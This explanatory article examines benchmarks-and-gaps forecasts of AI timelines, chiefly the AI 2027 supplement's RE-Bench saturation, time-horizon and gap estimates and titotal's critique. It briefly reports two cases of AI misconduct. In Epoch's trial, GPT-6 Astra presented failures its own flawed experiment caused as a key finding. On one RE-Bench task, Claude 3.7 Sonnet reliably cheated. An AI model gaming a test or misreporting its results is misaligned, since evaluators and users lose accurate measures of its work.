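# Benchmarks-and-gaps models: forecasting AI timelines by adding time for what benchmarks miss

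## What these models forecast and why they add time

A benchmarks-and-gaps model forecasts when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to take over a particular kind of work. The forecaster picks a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and estimates when AI systems will reach the top of it. The forecaster then adds time for the abilities that the work requires but the benchmark does not test. The fullest example is *Timelines Forecast*, which Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote with the forecasting company FutureSearch. It came out in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop over the following years.

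### Why a benchmark score is not enough

An AI system can get a top score on a benchmark and still be unable to do the job that the benchmark stands for. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, and often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their systems specifically to score well on a benchmark.

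The three researchers work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They tried the leading models on their organisation's routine work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, found that none of six models met it, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities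 index.

Shortfalls of this sort can close. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a basic chart-making task from their trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A benchmarks-and-gaps model rests on the expectation that the remaining shortfalls will close too, and that a forecaster can say roughly how long each will take. The method has three steps:

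1. Choose a benchmark close to the work in question, fix a score that counts as its useful top, and estimate when AI will reach that score. This point is the benchmark's saturation.
2. List the abilities that the work needs and that an AI at saturation would probably still lack. The AI progress needed to acquire each one is a gap.
3. Estimate the size of each gap in months and add the total to the saturation date.

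Suppose a forecaster expects saturation in January, and thinks AI will then need six months of further progress to handle vague instructions and three more to handle very large programs. The forecaster adds these nine months and predicts October. Lifland and Jurkovic also expect AI to speed up AI research along the way, so they measure gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If progress gets faster, a gap takes less calendar time to close.

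The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The first step extrapolates from past scores. For the third, Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data on two gaps, the length of tasks and the falling cost of running AI, but they acknowledge that they estimated the others much less rigorously.

### The April 2025 forecast

AI 2027 came from a small group that now works as the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", whose predictions Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as largely right. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the scenario full time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group knew of no good scenario that followed AI development all the way through. In their scenario,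 AI automates coding in early 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task about a year later.

The timelines forecast was one of several supplements to the story and did not produce the story's dates. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, that the timelines work came late, and that moving the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. The supplement mainly sets out the group's reasoning. Its numbers should be judged separately from the narrative, and the people who supplied them disagreed with one another.

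Lifland and Jurkovic each gave their own estimates. Jurkovic was then at Harvard and interning part-time at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. FutureSearch contributed three professional forecasters, two of whom estimated the individual gaps. All the forecasts assume no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to the hardware supply.

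### The superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder" internally. A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The agents must also be able to handle tasks in every area of the human researchers' expertise.

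For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents, and a job that takes the best engineer 30 working days would take an agent one day. The speed refers to finished tasks, so time an agent spends on failed attempts counts. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that the AI 2027 group expected companies to use for automated research by then. Coding here means writing the programs for experiments and running and monitoring the experiments, but not deciding which ones are worth running.

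Much of the interest in the milestone comes from this distinction between carrying out experiments and choosing them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in the companion supplement *Takeoff Forecast*, argue that coding is the easier half to automate because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to check than research decisions. They guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Their best guess is that AI software progress overall would be five times as fast, though they concede that they do not know the true figure.

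Even a factor of five would matter a great deal if it fed on itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland set out a sequence of later milestones, from an AI that matches the best human researchers at all of AI research to one that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. Starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median time to the end of that sequence is about one year, with very wide margins. If they are roughly right, the arrival of the superhuman coder is the date on which most later dates depend. Lifland gave AXRP the same reason for forecasting coding first: once AI research is automated, general capabilities might improve very quickly. (The group's later model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces, forecasts an "automated coder" instead.)

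### RE-Bench and the time horizon

The calculation starts with RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of seven research engineering tasks that resemble the everyday work of engineers at AI companies. Typical tasks include writing a script that trains a machine-learning model and making existing code run faster in PyTorch, a standard programming library for such models. A program scores each result using a measure such as the trained model's error or the code's running time, and participants can check their score as they work.

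RE-Bench has no simple pass mark because a result can always be somewhat better. Human experts who attempted the tasks had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, which they think is about what the best human would average in eight hours. They liked the benchmark because its tasks are close to real AI research, its ceiling is high, and it has human results. They also expected that the first AI to saturate it would fall short of a superhuman coder, because the tasks are self-contained and the score is always available.

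METR also contributed the time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as a length of task. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI may finish much sooner. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and timed people doing most of them. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

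AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to that decline. For an AI with a 50% time horizon *h*, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour should therefore succeed at tasks like the data conversion about half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the task lengths at which AIs succeed 80% of the time, are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so this AI's 80% horizon would be about 10 to 15 minutes.

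An AI's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in an ordinary job, because METR's tasks are nearly all in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it well.

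Time horizons appeal to forecasters because of their trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

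### How the forecasters express uncertainty

Lifland and Jurkovic give most of their estimates as a median and an 80% interval. The forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and has an 80% chance of being inside the interval, with a 10% chance of being below it and a 10% chance of being above it.

Lifland's median for the gap for handling large codebases is 3 months, with an interval from 0.5 to 18 months. He reached the ends by dividing and multiplying the median by six. The interval is therefore symmetrical in ratios, though not in months, and he considers his median as likely to be too high by a factor of six or more as too low by the same factor.

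A lognormal distribution has exactly this shape. It is a skewed curve that never falls below zero and has a long tail towards large values, and the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, which is the square root of their product:

√(0.5 × 18) = √9 = 3 months

All of the gaps follow this rule except the one for long tasks, which comes from a separate simulation. The average of Lifland's distribution for large codebases is about 8 months, well over twice its median, because a small chance of a very long delay pulls the average up. Adding the medians of several gaps skewed like this tends to give too short a total. The forecasters instead ran a simulation that draws a size for every gap many times.

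These intervals reflect a person's judgement, not margins of error computed from a sample. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the whole forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The simpler model in the same report

*Timelines Forecast* also contains a second model, which extends the time-horizon trend instead of using RE-Bench saturation and the list of gaps. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and estimates how long the horizon must become before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. It then calculates a date from the doubling time, which has a median of 4.5 months at the start, and adjusts for cost, speed and the lead of companies' internal models over their public ones.

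This model also allows for missing abilities, by raising the required horizon. Lifland thought it would be enough for an AI to do real-work tasks that take the best engineers six months. On METR's tasks, he raised the requirement to ten years. He did so partly because METR's human times come from people with less expertise and background knowledge, and partly because the tasks leave out some difficulties, above all poor feedback on whether the work is going well. The increase is twentyfold, or a little over four doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this adjustment alone adds about 19 months.

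Jurkovic set the same requirement at a month and a half. A reader who sees only the two figures cannot tell whether the forecasters disagree about feedback, the quality of METR's human times or something else. Lifland gave the benchmarks-and-gaps model significantly more weight because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly instead of adjusting the required horizon to cover them. Estimating each gap separately makes disagreements easier to find. On large codebases, for example, Lifland and Jurkovic both chose a median of 3 months, while the FutureSearch forecasters chose 11, partly because they doubted that so few data points could support the faster figure.

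## When a benchmark counts as solved

A benchmarks-and-gaps model adds the time needed to close the gaps to the date of saturation, so an error in that date carries into the final forecast. The date depends on the score the forecaster picks and the rules for reaching it, and the benchmark itself doesn't determine either.

This is true even when every answer is simply right or wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, has a maximum score of 100%, but probably 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, so models may never reach it. In a review of forecasts of AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI puts the practical maximum at around 90%. By the end of that year, the best model had reached 81%, though various models had together solved 87% of the problems.

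RE-Bench leaves more to the forecaster's judgement, because its scores have no fixed top.

### A threshold of 1.5

METR converts the results of all seven RE-Bench tasks to a common scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. One task is to speed up a script that gives a language model extra training. Google DeepMind's model report *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists a running time of 300 seconds for the original script and 94 seconds for the reference solution. A script that takes 94 seconds therefore scores 1, and a faster one scores more than 1.

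METR's paper on RE-Bench includes an estimated ceiling for each task. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe these ceilings in *AI 2025 Forecasts* as the best scores people could get in a week. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of the estimates to get 1.67, then set their threshold at 1.5 to make sure an AI could reach it. Their average covers all seven tasks, but their forecast uses only five. The midpoints range from about 1.2 to 2.3, so leaving out two tasks can move the average by as much as a quarter of a point.

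The threshold is far above what most experts achieve. After eight hours, the median expert score is 0.66 and the 90th percentile is 1.22. The best score among eight human attempts of eight hours each averages 1.27. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a score of 1.5, their figure for the best human, would beat about 95% of human attempts.

A lower threshold would have given an earlier saturation date, but the AI at that date would have been weaker, leaving larger gaps to close. Lifland and Jurkovic expect that agents at the 1.5 threshold would still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though they could sometimes work for hours with little help. A forecaster who changes the threshold also has to revise this description and then re-estimate the gaps.

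### Which tasks and attempts count

Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks. In one, Scaling Law Experiment, participants cannot see their score while they work, and an AI that makes many attempts and keeps the best would get credit for a lucky guess. In the other, Restricted MLM Architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR had not found a way to prompt it to attempt the task honestly.

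On the remaining five tasks, an AI may make many attempts and submit the one with the best score. Forecasters call this "best of *k*", where *k* is the number of attempts. At the end of 2024 the record was 0.61, set by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that made 128 attempts of 30 minutes each at every task. Lifland and Jurkovic allow best of *k* because people who attempt RE-Bench can also check their scores as they go. They took the rule from a survey by Binksmith and colleagues, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The survey did not allow best of *k* on SWE-bench Verified, because software engineers do not normally see the hidden tests that decide whether they have fixed a problem.

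The AI's computing bill for a task must also be no more than the wages needed to get an equally good result from a human. Claude's 128 attempts cost about $1,300, by the survey's estimate, compared with about $1,500 for a median human result after eight hours. Higher scores allow a larger budget. For example, the best-of-eight human result of 1.27 cost about $10,000.

The rules limit spending more tightly than time or the number of attempts. This makes saturation easier to reach, because AI can make many cheap attempts. Most real jobs have no scoring program to choose among 128 attempts, and Lifland and Jurkovic add a separate gap to account for this.

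### Fitting a curve to the scores

Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped path, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again near the top. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that RE-Bench would do the same and fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time:

*s*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *s* is the record score at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises (it has nothing to do with the *k* in "best of *k*"). At *t*₀ the score is half the ceiling and the curve bends: progress speeds up before this point and slows down after it. Setting the score to 1.5 and solving for the date gives

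*t* = *t*₀ + (1/*k*) × ln(1.5 / (*L* − 1.5))

The date depends heavily on the ceiling, *L*. If *L* is 2.0, the logarithm is about 1.1. As *L* falls towards 1.5, the difference in the bracket shrinks to zero and the date gets later without limit. If *L* is 1.5 or lower, the benchmark never saturates.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, rather than estimating it from the scores. This gives a ceiling below 1.5 only about a 2% chance. Binksmith and colleagues also put the highest possible score for people with unlimited time at around 2.0. With these assumptions, the curve reaches 1.5 some time in 2026, and raising or lowering the ceiling by 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. The 80% interval on Lifland and Jurkovic's graph reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they say it does not represent their real uncertainty.

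Another forecast from early 2025, cited in *Timelines Forecast*, was slower. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that RE-Bench scores would reach 1, well short of saturation, in 2027. The paper compares six forecasting methods, all of which use S-shaped curves. Two predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, such as the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and then convert that measure into a benchmark score. The most accurate method started from the release date and used a summary of the model's results on several benchmarks as the general measure. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the data behind the 2027 forecast had probably made it too cautious.

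### The dates in the simulation

The simulation does not use the fitted curve. Each forecaster supplied an 80% interval for the saturation date instead:

| Forecaster | Start of interval | End of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 | January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 | November 2026 |

Lifland and Jurkovic said they departed from the curve because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, so they expected actual progress to be slightly slower than the fit. This helps explain why Lifland's interval extends more than four years past 2026, but not why Jurkovic's most likely date is in 2025, earlier than the fit's.

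The most detailed criticism of this step came from titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist who went through the forecast's code in 2025. Part of the criticism is that logistic curves with very different ceilings look almost alike before they bend, so early scores are weak evidence of where progress will stop. When titotal fitted the ceiling along with the other parameters, it came out close to the scores that AI had already reached, which would mean that RE-Bench was nearly saturated at less than half of the threshold. titotal did not believe this result, but offered it as evidence that the scores could not determine the ceiling and that Lifland and Jurkovic had in effect guessed it. The date barely moved in their tests because they tried only ceilings well above 1.5, whereas a ceiling of 1.4 would have given no date.

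Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a forecaster should set the ceiling at the best score that seems achievable. The free fit put it at about 0.5, although METR's own reference solutions score 1.0 and there was good reason to think much higher scores were possible. They accepted that 2.0 was an estimate, but thought it better than no fit. They were right to reject the free fit, since AI systems scored above 1 within the year. But titotal's point about the data still holds, because the ceiling came from judgements about the tasks, and the early scores could not have corrected it if it had been somewhat too high.

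titotal also objected that the fit never enters the code. A reader who saw the graph could easily assume that its output fed the simulation, when in fact the forecasters had typed in their own dates. At first titotal went further and accused them of leaving these dates out of the written report, calling this a falsehood. titotal later withdrew that charge and apologised, because the dates do appear in a table in the section on RE-Bench, but maintained that the report should have made the difference from the fit very clear. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have explained it better. They defended the practice itself, however, and said that forecasters should be free to adjust a fitted estimate in the light of other evidence.

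The most damaging objection is that the model may not need a saturation date. METR's time-horizon data already cover AI ability in early 2025, and the first gap after saturation also concerns longer time horizons, so a forecaster could start from the measured horizon and extend the trend. Lifland and Jurkovic instead start from saturation and estimate the horizon and its doubling time at that point.

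The two routes can give different dates. Lifland's best guess was that an AI at saturation would have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours, ten times the 15 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 15 months at his median doubling time of 4.5 months. Counting from March 2025, that gives mid-2026. But titotal calculated that Lifland's median forecast for saturation was about 1.8 years away, around the start of 2027. The comparison is not exact, because the horizon at saturation is relative to top experts and METR's is not. Even so, titotal found that in one version of Lifland's forecast, AI progress seemed to stop for two years and then continue as before.

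Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded most of this. They liked the analysis of the inconsistency and agreed that the model could plausibly work without RE-Bench. They explained that the saturation step was partly left over from a version of the model they had built before METR published its time horizons.

### RE-Bench scores since April 2025

AI systems passed the human median almost immediately. By early May 2025, METR had found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored above that median on five tasks when given a total of 32 hours for each.

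The next large step came in November with Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model makes 24 attempts at each task, with two hours for each. The company repeatedly draws samples of 16 attempts, which represent 32 hours of work, and takes the best score in each sample. For Scaling Law Experiment it takes the average instead, so that luck doesn't count. Google DeepMind later gave the model's overall score as 1.04, while Epoch AI gives 1.13, so small differences between published scores may not mean much.

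Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026, scoring 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer. It cut one script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time the reference solution takes.

These scores are not directly comparable with the threshold of 1.5. Google's average and Lifland and Jurkovic's each cover five of the seven tasks, but they have only three tasks in common. Google leaves out two tasks that need internet access, which Lifland and Jurkovic kept, and includes the two that they dropped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on one of these four tasks. The human scores are not directly comparable either, because people had eight hours and most of the published human figures cover all seven tasks.

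With that caution, the results give a rough idea of how much the date of saturation depends on the score that a forecaster picks:

| Threshold | What it represents | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Median expert after eight hours | By May 2025 |
| 1.0 | Reference solution | November 2025 |
| 1.22 | 90th-percentile expert after eight hours | February 2026 |
| 1.5 | Estimated average of the best expert | Unclear |

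A simple pass mark makes the benchmark look closer to solved. METR uses one when it calculates time horizons, counting an attempt as a pass if it beats the human experts' average score. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset of METR's results in this form, Claude Opus 4.5 has a success rate of 62% and its successor, Opus 4.6, 97%. By that standard Opus 4.6 had nearly solved the benchmark, but a model can beat the average expert almost every time and still score well below 1.5.

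It is unclear whether any AI has reached a score of 1.5 under the rules that Lifland and Jurkovic set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had not in February 2026, but much stronger models have come out since, and a rough calculation suggests that they may have. A logistic curve through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026 reaches 1.5 in about July 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, and in the autumn if it is 1.67. Both dates agree with the original fit, but the calculation relies on only two scores, from different sets of tasks, and assumes a value for the ceiling, which was in dispute.

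The median respondent to the survey by Binksmith and colleagues expected a RE-Bench record of 1.1 by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported a record of 1.13. Epoch adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, RE-Bench was the survey question on which Kokotajlo and Larsen, of the AI 2027 group, did worst compared with other respondents, because they predicted faster progress than occurred. The forecast of a score of 1 in 2027 was more than a year too late, so Lifland and Jurkovic were right to call it too cautious.

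Their own saturation dates are harder to check. Jurkovic's most likely date passed with the record at about 1.1, and his interval ended in November 2026. Lifland's interval has four years left. To check them, someone would have to test a current model on the five tasks of the original forecast and compare its cost with human wages. The AI 2027 group has since turned to other evidence. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists what the group planned to watch most closely that year: how much AI speeds up research, what AI companies earn, and how long the coding time horizon is. For other benchmarks, it refers readers to a survey.

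## How a gap is defined and how its size is estimated

A gap runs from one milestone to the next, and each milestone describes something an AI can do. The first milestone is the saturation of RE-Bench and the last is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic placed six more in between. Most of the six repeat the previous milestone and add one difficulty. For example, an early milestone requires an AI to complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests to check its work. A later one requires the same projects, but with no tests and only a vague description of what to build.

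### Why the gaps can be added together

Every milestone includes the requirements of the one before it, so an AI that meets a later milestone has also met the earlier ones. Let *T*₀ be the point at which AI saturates RE-Bench, and let *T*₁ to *T*₇ be the points at which it first meets each of the seven later milestones. The size of a gap is the difference between two neighbouring points, and the seven differences add up to

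(*T*₁ − *T*₀) + (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + … + (*T*₇ − *T*₆) = *T*₇ − *T*₀

The intermediate points cancel out, leaving the distance from saturation to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic measure this distance in 2024-months, or months of progress at the 2024 pace.

The sizes of separate missing abilities would not add up in this way, because AI can improve at several things at once. Suppose that AI at saturation needs six months of progress to cope with vague instructions and four months to manage several projects. If it makes both kinds of progress at the same time, it will have both abilities after six months, not ten. In an ordered series, the forecaster enters six months for the first gap and only the remaining time for the second, which here is zero.

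The size of a gap therefore depends on its place in the order. Lifland thinks an AI that can already handle long tasks and large codebases has most of the skills it needs to run several projects, so he gives that ability a very small gap. If that gap had come first, it would probably have been larger and the later gaps smaller. Anyone who uses one of these figures in another forecast needs to know which abilities the original forecaster assumed AI would already have.

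Task length is an exception to the step-by-step design. Once AI has crossed any other gap, that difficulty stays at the same level in all later milestones, but the tasks can keep getting longer. This is because Lifland and Jurkovic treat length as a general measure of difficulty, which increases when a task gets harder in some other way. They start with tasks that take people about a month and guess that AI will be able to do tasks of about six months by the end of the series. The later gaps therefore include some of the growth in time horizons.

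### The seven gaps

Four of the gaps come from METR's November 2024 paper on RE-Bench, which listed the main differences between saturating the benchmark and doing real AI research. These are the length of tasks, the complexity of the code, the quality of feedback and the number of projects that interact. Lifland and Jurkovic added specialization, cost and speed, and a remainder for anything else. In order, the gaps are:

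1. Time horizon: completing software projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests.
2. Engineering complexity: changing more than 20,000 lines of code in files that total more than 500,000 lines.
3. Feedback loops: working from a vague description, with no tests supplied.
4. Parallel projects: working on separate projects whose codebases have to fit together.
5. Specialization: working on the actual projects of leading AI companies.
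6. Cost and speed: running 30 times as many agents as there are human engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster.
7. Other difficulties: overcoming whatever still separates that AI from a superhuman coder.

For the first five, the AI must succeed 80% of the time and match a person's cost and speed. Placing cost and speed late in the list makes sense because Jurkovic expects the first AI with the other abilities to be too expensive for everyday use.

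### Cases that strain the definition

AI need not acquire abilities in the order listed. In early 2025 it was already cheap and fast at short tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that on METR's tasks it was about five times as fast as people on average, and perhaps five to ten times cheaper. That AI had not met the sixth milestone, for cost and speed, because it had not met the first. But its speed and low cost should make the gap to the sixth milestone smaller once AI has met the first five. Jurkovic allows for this, and thinks the first AI able to do the work might be cheap from the start.

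The order would fail if a superhuman coder didn't need one of the milestones. Suppose AI agents reorganised a company's software into small, separate pieces and never had to work on 500,000 lines at once. A superhuman coder could then arrive before AI met the second milestone, and the forecast would wrongly add time for reaching it.

A single advance can also close two gaps. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that AI would probably have learned to plan well by the time it could do long tasks in large codebases, and that good planning would also help it work without tests. The forecaster has to subtract this shared progress from the later gap, because the simulation cannot detect double counting. The simulation does assume that gaps tend to be long or short together, with a correlation of 0.7, but this changes the spread of the total without removing any double counting.

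Lifland and Jurkovic regard their gap sizes as genuine predictions because each milestone describes something measurable. They acknowledge that no existing benchmark could settle the predictions, since AI will have saturated all the relevant ones before it reaches the milestones, but they think it plausible that someone will create harder ones. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects that the gaps are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so there is no good way to validate them. That was true when the forecasters chose their numbers, though a later benchmark could show whether they had chosen well. Some gaps would be hard to check even with new benchmarks. For example, only the AI companies can test a system on their own internal projects, and the seventh gap has no specified ability to test.

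### Who supplied the numbers

For each gap after the first, the forecasters gave an 80% interval in 2024-months. The published figures list Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates separately but combine those of FutureSearch's two forecasters, so they do not show how far those two disagreed. According to FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), the company's team included a former MIT researcher in cognitive science and a mathematician who ranks among the top forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus.

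The three sets of estimates are not independent, so agreement between them adds little evidence that they are right. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explains in a post on the disagreements that FutureSearch adopted the other forecasters' method. All the forecasters also estimated the same list of gaps. Jurkovic uses Lifland's reasoning on large codebases and mostly agrees with Lifland on cost and speed.

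The decimals can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. For cost and speed, Lifland worked out a range from past trends, widened it "a little more for good measure" to between 0.1 and 4 years, and entered this as 1 to 48 months. His median of 6.9 months is the geometric mean of those two endpoints rather than a direct estimate.

The gaps differ greatly in how much data the forecasters had. This table lists them roughly from most to least:

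| Gap | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's measurements and their doubling time |
| Cost and speed | Past falls in the cost of a given level of AI performance |
| Engineering complexity | A rough trend in lines of code across METR's tasks |
| Feedback loops | A guess at how far RE-Bench scores depend on repeated, scored attempts |
| Specialization | A judgement that AI adapts quickly to a company's work |
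| Parallel projects | A judgement that earlier milestones cover most of the skills |
| Other difficulties | A judgement about difficulties not on the list |

Even for the gaps at the top of the table, someone had to judge whether a past trend would continue and whether it applied to a much more capable AI.

Research on judgement gives a reason to be wary of the intervals. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews experiments in which people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges 20 to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Experts can do badly too, as when seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did.

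The gap intervals are much wider than is usual in engineering. The top of Lifland's interval for cost and speed is 48 times the bottom. Such wide intervals are less likely to be overconfident, but nobody can check their calibration until AI has crossed some of the gaps.

### The gap for unknown difficulties

The seventh gap is an allowance for difficulties that are not on the list. The last column below gives its share of each forecaster's total, using the sum of the seven medians as a rough measure of that total:

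| Forecaster | Median (2024-months) | 80% interval | Share of summed medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 13% |
| Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 9% |
| FutureSearch | 14.7 | 2 to 58.8 | 20% |

An AI at the sixth milestone already seems close to a superhuman coder, since many copies of it can work at great speed on the real projects of leading AI companies. The seventh gap allows for the possibility that this AI would still fail at part of the job for a reason the first six milestones don't cover. This gap includes only missing abilities. Lifland and Jurkovic account for outside factors, such as geopolitics and the economy, in a separate adjustment to the final forecast.

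Lifland and Jurkovic give almost no reasoning for the size of this gap. Their summary describes it as "Accounting for unknown unknowns", and neither shows a calculation. Jurkovic's figures are the same as his figures for engineering complexity and for feedback loops, which suggests he used a standard answer for a gap he found hard to size. Lifland's median is 5.5 months, but a lognormal distribution with his interval has an average of about 13 months.

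FutureSearch wrote more, but its reasoning is hard to interpret. In *Timelines Forecast*, it gives the same explanation, word for word, for the seventh gap and for feedback loops: planning, the lack of feedback that is easy to get, AI agents' heavy use of the scoring program, and the need to remember what many different people in a company want. If FutureSearch's forecasters based both gaps on these reasons, they probably counted some progress twice. But the repetition may be an editing mistake, because Schwarz gives a different reason for the seventh gap.

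Schwarz considers communication among agents the most likely unforeseen difficulty. Even when a person has chosen the project, such as speeding up one piece of code, a team of agents must still decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results. FutureSearch also argues that programmers rely on vast knowledge of their organisation and co-workers, and that the other forecasters could be underestimating the delay this will cause.

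These concerns are reasonable, but someone who can name a difficulty can also write a milestone for it. If communication among agents had its own gap, readers could compare the forecasters' estimates of it, and the seventh gap could cover only difficulties that nobody had thought of. As it is, FutureSearch's larger figure may reflect more doubt about unknown difficulties, or more suspected difficulties that have no gap of their own.

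FutureSearch's published figure of 14.7 months also doesn't match the geometric mean of 2 and 58.8, which is 10.8. If the simulation treated this gap like the others, it used a median of about 11 months for FutureSearch, roughly a quarter less than the published figure.

### How people judge "all other problems"

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees*, which appears in a 2012 collection, reports an experiment on a similar kind of judgement, first published in 1978. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents in systems such as nuclear plants. The experiment used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start.

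They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start, and to say how many of the delays each cause was responsible for. One group of 93 students saw a tree with six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "All Other Problems". Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with only three of the six causes and "All Other Problems". Nobody told these two groups that causes had been left out, but the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

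If the students had allowed properly for the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share of the delays into "All Other Problems". They moved only a small part of it, as the figures that Slovic and colleagues give show:

| Group and missing causes | "Other", full tree | "Other", short tree | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
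| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but they too gave "All Other Problems" only about half the share it should have received. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the short one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

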